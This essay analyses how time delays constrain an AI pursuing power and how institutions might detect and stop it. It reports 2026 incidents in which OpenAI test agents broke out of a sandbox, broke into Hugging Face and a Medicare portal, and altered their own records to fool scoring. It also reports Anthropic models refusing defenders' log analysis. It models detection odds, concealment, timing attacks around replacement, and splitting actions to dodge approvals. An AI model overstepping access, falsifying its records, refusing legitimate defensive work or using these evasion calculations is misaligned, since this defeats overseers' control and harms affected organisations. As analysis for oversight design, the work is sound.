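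Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript software. Its developers wrote it in the language Zig, which left them to release memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

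Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. After they had translated the files, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies worked through in batches, with two of them checking whatever a third had written for faults. They then worked on Bun's own tests. Two days after the full suite first ran on the build servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The full suite passed on all six platforms 11 days after the project began. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

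Bun suited this method unusually well. The old version defined the right behaviour, and the tests, with more than a million checks, could run on either version. Sumner started Bun in 2021, and many of the tests presumably check for faults that users found in the years since. The fast feedback in May 2026 therefore depended partly on slow feedback that the project had already collected.

The tests also missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, an instruction ran normally in the developers' test builds but was missing from the version for users. In another, the new code could handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

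Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, but on 8 July the public could still get it only as a preview. Anthropic had been shipping it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in his copy. The translation took 11 days instead of a year, about 33 times as fast. If a human translation had needed the same 55 days of preview, the whole project would have taken 420 days instead of 66, so the overall speed-up was about 6.4 times. It would be smaller if both versions needed a longer preview.

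### A simulated network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

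AISI doesn't report how long the models took, so the results don't show how much faster they were than a person. The networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Under those conditions, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. A defender who noticed the first attempt could change the network before the second, so the attempts would no longer be independent.

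### Turning software and money into other kinds of power

Unless software alone is enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI seeking one will at some point need chips, factories, staff or legal rights. The question is whether its fast gains let it get these without the usual delays.

Suppose an AI earns a billion dollars in a month by selling software. The payments arrive in seconds, but how quickly the AI can spend the money well depends on what it wants to buy. It could rent computers within minutes if a supplier had some free. It could buy a company that already owned a factory, though the owners would have to agree and a regulator might have to approve the sale. If it wanted a new chip factory, construction would take about two years, and a new power plant might wait nearly five years for a grid connection.

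Buying existing capacity is much faster than building new capacity, but it doesn't add to the total. An AI whose plan needs 1 percent of the world's advanced chips might buy or rent them in months. If the plan needs ten times as many chips as exist, the AI has to wait for factories to be built, however much money it has.

Legal power is even harder to convert into faster feedback. Money can buy better lawyers, but the median wait for US federal cases that go to trial is still nearly three years. Possessions also depend on institutions that can take them back. For instance, a bank can freeze an account, and an AI operating through a front company wouldn't know whether its bank was suspicious until the bank acted.

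The most direct way to turn a fast channel into physical effects is to take control of existing machines. Someone who takes over a factory's software can change what its machines do at once, without building anything. But the machines can do only what they were designed for, and they need people to supply and repair them. Fast channels therefore help most with plans that need things that already exist and that their owners will sell, share or fail to protect.

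### Why AI research is only partly fast

AI research might be the most valuable fast channel, because success there improves the AI that does the planning. An AI can rewrite a training program and check within minutes that it runs. But it has to train a model to learn whether the change produces a better one, which can take from minutes for a tiny model to months for a leading one.

A shortage of computing power makes these waits longer. If an experiment needs 10,000 chip-days and divides evenly among chips, it takes one day on 10,000 chips and 100 days on 100 chips.

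In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said that slow and expensive experiments were the strongest objection to the idea of a sudden acceleration in AI research, though not a decisive one. He suggested that AI researchers could catch more bugs before a run started, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study the results for longer. Many improvements also avoid full retraining. Better prompts and tools often need no training, and fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, often takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it originally.

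Davidson also showed how large gains in training efficiency let researchers retrain more quickly. If training became 10,000 times as efficient, a three-month run would have the effect of 10,000 times the old computation. A one-month run would have a third of that effect, about 3,333 times the old computation, but would produce the new model two months sooner.

Even a short minimum wait limits how sudden the acceleration can be. If each round doubles efficiency and takes at least a month, efficiency can grow at most about 4,000-fold in a year. Once efficiency was doubling every month, growth could accelerate further only if each round produced a larger gain.

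How much the waits matter depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Demirer and colleagues also used for coding. If σ is above 1, adding researchers, human or AI, can keep raising output with the same computing power, but if it is below 1, output approaches a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu argue that with σ below 1, better software alone could cause runaway progress only if a human team of fixed size could too, which they find implausible.

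One study examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From 27 yearly observations, the researchers estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) at 2.58, which means that thinking substitutes easily for computation. They then measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the latest models it could run. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of thinking makes up for a missing experiment.

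Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. They identify the quantity that matters but do not establish whether it is above or below 1.

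A related ceiling applies if AI can do only some of the tasks in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that a research team could achieve with unlimited computing power:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the human labour available, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the humans could do alone. If σ is close to zero, the ceiling is only 10 times, the same as in Amdahl's law. Raising AI's share to 99 percent raises these ceilings to 10,000 and 100 times, so the ceiling may matter little once people do only a few of the tasks.

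In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or more computing power for training. For that to happen, they calculate, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. This is a rough estimate based on the gains that AI engineers report, and they think the figure has been rising. AI is therefore probably speeding up its own development already, but not by enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

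### Measuring something sooner

Cancer researchers often measure whether a tumour shrinks because they would have to wait years to learn whether patients live longer. The tumour's size is a *proxy outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for the slow result that matters. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run online experiments, describes the simplest way to use a proxy, which is to treat the short-run effect on some measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect.

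*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of a late outcome. The method needs data from an experiment, showing who received a treatment and each person's early measures, and a second dataset with other people's early measures and late outcomes. A researcher uses the second dataset to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome, applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

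Suppose a trial of smaller classes raises reading scores by 4 points and maths scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in reading goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each point in maths with a 1 point higher chance. The predicted effect is

4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

and the school has it years before any of the pupils finish.

This prediction is valid under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also sets out:

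1. The treated and untreated groups are alike apart from the treatment, once the researcher adjusts for known differences. Random assignment takes care of this.
2. The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. If smaller classes also make pupils more persistent, and test scores don't capture that, the prediction will miss it.
3. The early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

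The second is the hardest to check because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so a researcher can't use them to test it.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside Riverside's later results and predicted them using data from the other three sites. With six quarters of employment data, the prediction came close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment, which would have saved seven and a half years of waiting. Its standard error was also 35 percent smaller than that of a direct measurement, a reduction that would otherwise require a sample about 2.4 times as large.

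Researchers still had to wait nine years to learn how the early measures related to the late ones. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of tested indices that later researchers could use for similar programmes. An AI could search such a library instantly, but the library would help less with a plan unlike anything people have tried.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examines how well these predictions work in routine business decisions. It covers 200 tests at Netflix and compares predictions from two weeks of data with results after two months. Of the changes that looked good after two weeks, 79 percent also looked good after two months. The early predictions identified 65 percent of all the changes that looked good after two months. With two-week tests, Netflix would need to run about 53 percent more tests to find as many good changes, but it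 could run about four of them one after another in two months.

The choice of proxy matters too. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index matched, after only the first month, the effect on 18-month revenue. But when the researchers chose which customers to target based directly on revenue from the first one to six months, they did not detectably improve on existing practice.

A proxy can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Keen customers may both use a service more and stay with it longer, so past data can exaggerate how much extra use causes people to stay. A company that relies on such data might adopt a change that raises use in the short term but drives customers away later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox. A planner that searches thousands of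 plans for the best proxy score is especially likely to choose one with this problem, for the same reason that a search tends to find a simulator's mistakes.

### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

In the late 1960s, hospitals began monitoring the heart rhythms of heart attack patients. Doctors noticed extra heartbeats and suspected that these could lead to a fatal rhythm. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* reports that doctors treated the extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped.

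The proxy was convenient because a monitor quickly shows whether a drug has suppressed the extra beats, while deaths take months to accumulate. A pilot study that started in 1982 tested four drugs and a placebo on 500 patients. According to the trial record on Veeva, the study was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected the number of deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested this. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so all of them had already done well on the proxy, and randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about 37 more deaths than the placebo group's rate would predict. The American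 College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts survival after a year at 90 percent on the drugs and 95 percent on placebo.

A surrogate index would have led to the same mistake. Suppose that among untreated patients, 8 percent of those with frequent extra beats died within a year, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The index would then predict that suppressing the beats halves the risk of death. More records would only make that wrong prediction more precise. The second assumption fails here because the drugs also affected survival in ways the count of extra beats did not capture. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the drugs made death from a disturbed rhythm 3.6 times as likely.

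By the rule of 16, using the average of the two death rates, a trial needs about 380 patients per group to detect a difference this large. Such a trial would have taken about ten months of follow-up, plus time to recruit. Doctors didn't wait for one, and the practice went untested for two decades.

CAST is famous for how badly its proxy failed, so it can't tell us how often proxies fail. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also warns against extending CAST's result too far, since doctors later applied it to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. A proxy seems reasonable for a decision that a planner can easily reverse, such as a change to a web page, but much riskier for one that it can't undo.

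### Making the process itself faster

A better instrument is the most lasting way to shorten a wait. If a plan has n waits left and a new instrument cuts each one from w days to v, the planner saves n × (w − v) days. The instrument is worth waiting for if the planner can develop and check it in less time than that. An instrument that halves 60-day waits has to be ready within 60 days if two waits are left, but could take eight years if 100 are left.

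The Human Genome Project had many repetitive steps left, so better equipment was worth the investment. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* puts the final cost at $300 million below the $3 billion budget. But the project's dates don't quite fit the supplement's claim that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years. The project began in 1990. Researchers announced a draft of about 90 percent of the genome in June 2000 and declared the sequence finished in April 2003. The fastest stretch therefore came before the final two years, and closing most of the remaining gaps took nearly three more years. The supplement also doesn't separate the effect of better equipment from that of competition with Celera, a private company sequencing the genome at the same time, so its explanation remains unconfirmed.

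Paying can shorten some waits without new technology. The US patent office sells faster examination, but this works partly by making other applicants wait longer, so it would help much less if thousands of AIs paid than if only one did. Preparing later steps before earlier ones finish also saves time, as it did for the COVID-19 vaccine, if the planner can accept wasting that preparation when a trial fails.

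Delays set by rules are harder for outsiders to shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example from the pandemic. Almost a month passed between when Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial results and when outside experts met to advise the FDA on authorising the vaccine. The FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, and an AI that read the trial data in a minute would not have shortened that notice period.

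The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Red tape is a good target because queues and procedures account for most of the longest waits. The project also cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they use AI daily or several times a week, but this doesn't show that they make decisions faster.

Such an AI could help by doing officials' work or by persuading them to change the rules. If it examined patents, for example, the queue would get shorter as long as people with authority accepted its decisions and applicants didn't use AI to file many more applications. A persuasive argument may get a quick decision from one official, but a new rule often needs public notice or a vote, and opponents may challenge it in court. Unless someone can suspend the rules in an emergency, the first reform has to go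 through the existing procedure, with its usual delays.

### How fast factories could multiply

An AI could avoid many waits on other people if it had its own factories and robots. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses of AI face more obstacles, especially where they require new robots and refitted factories, but doesn't think these are insurmountable with AI's help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years and that explosive industrial expansion would follow. It bases this largely on its estimate that AI's total thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. But it expects slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

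Growth in thinking is only an input to industrial growth. How quickly factories can multiply depends on how much equipment each one makes and how long a new one takes to build. Suppose each factory makes enough machines and robots to equip m new factories a year, and each new factory takes τ years to build before it starts work. The factories that open today are those that builders started τ years ago, when there were fewer factories to supply them. If the number of factories grows at a steady rate g, that rate satisfies

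g = m × e^(−gτ)

and the number doubles every 0.69/g years.

| Time to build a factory | Each equips 1 new factory a year | 10 a year | 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Doubles every 19.5 months | 7.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 year | 14.7 months | 4.8 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 months | 11.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |

If a factory takes two years to build, about the present average for a chip factory, making each factory 100 times as productive speeds up the doubling only about 4.6 times. Building time matters more as factories become more productive. Cutting it from two years to six months shortens the doubling time by about 40 percent in the first column and by about 65 percent in the last.

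The factories have to double about ten times to grow a thousandfold, which takes about 16 years in the table's slowest case and a little over a year in its fastest. The disagreement about an industrial explosion is therefore largely about two numbers that nobody has measured for a fully automated industry. Sceptics can point out that the formula leaves out things such as mines, power lines and permits, since whichever of these grows most slowly will eventually hold back the rest. Optimists can reply that an AI would start with the world's existing factories, and that refitting a factory may be much faster than building one.

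The growth in the table also begins only when the first such factory works. Until then, the AI has to find faults in its designs through ordinary rounds of building and testing, which depend on human construction crews, human suppliers and any permits the site requires.

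## What the delays mean in a contest between AI and human institutions

The construction crews, suppliers and officials that an AI waits for may also notice what it is doing and try to stop it. Their response takes time too, because they must notice a sign of trouble, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a similar cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that the side that completes it faster has the advantage.

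### Which side finishes first

People can stop a plan only if

response time < rounds left × time per round

where the response time runs from the first visible sign until the countermeasures work. Suppose a plan has six rounds left when it first becomes visible, and people need 90 days to stop it. If each round takes 60 days, the AI needs another 360 days and people finish about nine months before it does. If each round takes 10 days, the AI finishes in 60 days, a month before they are ready. Halving the length of the AI's rounds helps it as much as doubling the human response time would.

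Even a long delay gives little protection if the human response takes longer. If the US government could stop a new chip factory only by winning a federal civil trial, the ruling would typically come too late, because such cases take longer to reach trial than the factory takes to build. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but only if someone asks for one and brings enough evidence.

The AI may also gain strength while people prepare, just as some errors grow while a planner waits. If its resources double every 30 days and people take 90 days to respond, they will face an AI with eight times the resources it had at the first warning.

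### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to agents in a test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
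| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing with new protections |
| 8 July | Agents get around the protections and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
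| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents. After one agent found a way to extract data, hundreds were using it within hours, Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). If each round took the agents six hours, they could have completed 36 in those nine days.

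OpenAI was also slow to act on what its staff noticed. One team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission on 26 May. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, identified the test responsible but let it continue. In early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. The company now accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

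Within two days of the alert on 5 July, OpenAI staff had investigated, shut the service down and added protections. But the agents found another way out about a day after testing resumed, because the new protections dealt with the particular weakness they had used and not with their tendency to look for weaknesses.

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack on its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Defenders can therefore use fast channels too, though their AI tools may refuse some of the work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the records of the attack because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese model without that restriction.

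### The Medicare portal

The response to another OpenAI incident took months. An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
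|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
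| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations | 144 |

Albanese gave the date of access as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The two dates agree because it was still 18 June in universal time.

Of the 88 days between the access and the agency's confirmation, OpenAI took up to 54 to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The agency's confirmation took another five days. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unseen for almost 36 hours. Calling the right official directly would have avoided that delay, but telling the agency by 12 August would have saved at least 29 days.

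Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, but he now thinks it is better to tell them early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

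OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing billions of past runs, and it has since warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have entered their systems improperly. By October it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records. AI can make such investigations much faster, but someone first has to decide to pay for them.

### What these cases leave out

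Both incidents took place in software, where a 90-day human response is far too slow. Building a chip factory takes two years, which is long enough for eight such responses. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about who would win a contest over a plan that takes years.

Slow plans may also be easier to notice, because a factory needs suppliers, inspectors and builders, any of whom might become suspicious. But they may be harder to notice because building a factory looks like ordinary business, and nobody keeps a searchable record of everything these people see and say, like the one OpenAI kept of its agents' runs.

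The agents were also trying to complete assigned tasks, and neither investigation found a long-term plan to gain power. A system with such a plan would have more reason to avoid attention.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because they exclude incidents that nobody noticed. Using only public data, Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 organisations whose data OpenAI's agents had reached between March and September. El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة* adds that some of the records were deleted or inaccessible, so the company could not rule out access to sensitive data. The average delay over all incidents is probably longer than the delays in the tables suggest.

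### How visible trials add up

Every real trial gives somebody a chance to notice it. If the chance is q each time and the trials are independent, then

chance that n trials all go unnoticed = (1 − q)^n

If each trial has a 5 percent chance of being noticed, the chance that none is noticed is 54 percent over 12 trials and about 5 percent over 60. An AI that can use better inference or simulation to run fewer trials is therefore more likely to avoid notice, and it also saves time.

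Running trials in parallel saves time but makes the planner more likely to be noticed. In the six-step drug procedure, a planner could finish in six rounds with 60 trials or in three rounds with 300. If each trial had a 5 percent chance of being noticed, the chance of staying unnoticed throughout would fall from about 1 in 20 with 60 trials to about 1 in 5 million with 300.

Noticing a plan helps only if it happens early enough. The next table assumes that the plan has 12 trials run one after another, that somebody has a 5 percent chance of noticing any given trial as it starts, and that a response takes 90 days.

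| Length of each trial | Length of the plan | Chance that somebody notices | Chance that the response comes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 720 days | 46% | 43% |
| 10 days | 120 days | 46% | 14% |
| 5 days | 60 days | 46% | 0% |

The AI makes equally many visible moves in each row, but when they follow one another quickly, most of the warnings come too late.

Trials are rarely independent, because the same monitor often watches all of them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the monitor detects one trial in ten, and a 50 percent chance that it can't detect this kind of trial at all. The average detection rate is still 5 percent per trial, but the chance that all 60 trials go unnoticed is about 50 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the trials were independent. Running more trials would not lower that chance below 50 percent.

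Dependence can also help the defenders, since one discovery may expose many earlier trials. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its old records and found incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. An AI could lose the benefit of 60 careful moves through one mistake.

People don't always act on the trials they notice, as the alert on 27 June shows. If they act effectively on only one in five, the chance of being stopped falls to 1 percent per trial, and the chance that all 60 trials go ahead is 55 percent. Staff often have good reasons to discount an alert. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms in a billion runs.

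### Who would use the extra time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow processes to give people many opportunities to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a long chain of causes links an improvement in AI to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks appear when people use AI. Individuals, companies and governments can act at many points along that chain. Many limits on an AI system also lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

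They recommend that policy aim for resilience, meaning the ability to adapt quickly to unpredicted harm. But they note that institutions can be very slow to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Institutions that change this slowly may also fail to act on a warning in time.

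The incidents of 2026 give both sides some support. Agents that were far from taking over anything made enough mistakes that people discovered what they were doing, and OpenAI strengthened its security as a result. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) lists mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour among the Australian government's recommendations. But the government published those recommendations almost five months after the breach and still had to turn them into law.

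People who doubt that slow processes will provide enough warning think a capable AI could do most of its planning where nobody can see it, and make visible moves only when they have an innocent explanation. It could also wait to act until it no longer needed many trials.

Concealment doesn't require very advanced AI. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, which independently investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that the agents put a great deal of effort into altering the records of their own actions. The agents did this to deceive the test's automatic scoring system, not to hide a plan from human investigators. Still, people can't assume that an AI's own records of what it did are accurate.

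An AI might not need to hide if people welcomed its help. A company could ask it to design a factory, hire the builders and run the production line. Every trial would be visible, but nobody would want to stop it, and the owners would pay for the equipment and deal with the permits. The AI would still have to wait for the factory, but the delay would give people no warning. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a world in which competition leaves people as "CEOs on paper". Narayanan expects this to happen but isn't sure it is a safety risk.

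Power that an AI gains this way is weaker than it looks while people can take it back. Owners can replace a manager, and a government can close a factory. The danger comes when they no longer can, perhaps because the business would fail without the AI or its systems control the means of enforcement. That point may be hard to recognise, since each step towards it could be a sensible business decision.

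### What waiting costs an AI

An AI that depends on people to run power stations and make chips has a strong reason to wait. If it acted before machines could do that work, it might lose the electricity and equipment it runs on. Waiting may also bring it more robots, more access and more trust.

Developers replace their models often. A replacement might not share its predecessor's aims, so an AI with a plan that takes years would have to avoid being replaced, influence its successor or run copies of itself elsewhere. Running copies requires computers and money, and getting them gives people more chances to notice.

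Suppose an AI that acts now has a 10 percent chance of success, while one that waits two years has a 50 percent chance if nobody has replaced it by then. With a 5 percent risk of replacement each month, it has a 29 percent chance of lasting two years, so waiting gives it a 15 percent chance of success overall and is the better choice. With a 10 percent monthly risk, it has only an 8 percent chance of lasting, and waiting lowers its chance of success to 4 percent. Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting less attractive and could provoke an earlier attempt, though by a weaker system that would probably need more trials.

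Waiting is also risky for an AI because another developer's AI might become more capable in the meantime, take the same resources or expose the plan. Mistakes by careless AIs can also lead developers to tighten safeguards against more patient ones. After agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to isolate its tests better and watch its models' reasoning more closely, which makes it harder for any later model to hide something.

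But defences do not improve everywhere at the same rate. An organisation that never learns of a breach has no reason to repair the weakness. If people meanwhile give AI systems more control over factories, banks and weapons, an AI could gain more from waiting than it loses to improved defences. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Delays that people impose

When an AI's actions take effect too quickly for people to respond, institutions can add a delay. A company might require an independent person to approve large payments, or make an AI wait a day before it changes the software that controls a power station.

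Luuk argues for such delays because they greatly reduced the superintelligent agent's speed advantage in the digital setting of his simulation. He concludes that delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, since these agents waste little time elsewhere. This is true relative to total time, which grew almost fivefold for the superintelligent agent and by about 60 percent for the regular one. But the delays added less absolute time for the superintelligent agent, about 41 units compared with 56 for the regular one. People trying to stop an AI need a certain number of days, so the added time matters more to them than the change in the ratio.

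Luuk recommends separating duties, so that persuading or deceiving one official isn't enough, and requiring approvals that depend on physical keys or a second means of communication. If an AI could persuade half of all approvers, it would get past three independent ones only one time in eight. But if all three relied on the same AI-written summary, one good deception might persuade them all, and the AI's chance of getting past them could be close to one half.

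An imposed delay, such as a day's wait before a major action, is also pointless if nobody examines the request or if the reviewer can't understand it in that time. At OpenAI, the staff who looked into the alert on 27 June had the chance to stop the test but advised against stopping it. An approver with different information and no stake in finishing the test might have decided differently.

Luuk accepts that approval can't stop an agent that gets around it and acts before anyone responds, for instance by transferring money at machine speed. Some people argue that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligent AI would find. Luuk replies that the AI would still have to locate the flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before the defenders did, and that how hard each step is depends on how people built the system. Luuk's reply is a good reason to improve the design, but it doesn't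 show that any existing design is good enough.

Approvals also delay useful work. If each approval took five minutes, approving all the actions of an agent that takes 1,000 a day would require more than 80 hours of human attention daily. If only ten of those actions needed approval, reviewing them would take less than an hour. Institutions therefore have to require approval only for the actions that matter most, but an AI might divide a major action into many small ones that need no approval.

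The pressure to remove approvals grows as AI gets faster. A one-day review adds 10 percent to a task that takes ten days, but it makes a one-hour task take 25 hours. Companies that skip the review can then move much faster than those that keep it. Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken approvals for this reason. The software firm that doubled its developers' output with AI gives some evidence of this, since it kept pace mostly by letting more changes through without human review.

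Rules that require every company to wait could reduce this pressure, because nobody would gain an advantage by skipping the wait. Such rules would be easiest to accept for slow projects. A day's delay adds about 0.1 percent to the time needed to build a chip factory, but people already have plenty of time to respond during construction. The same delay adds a much larger percentage to the time a software project takes, and the natural waits in software are too short for people to respond.
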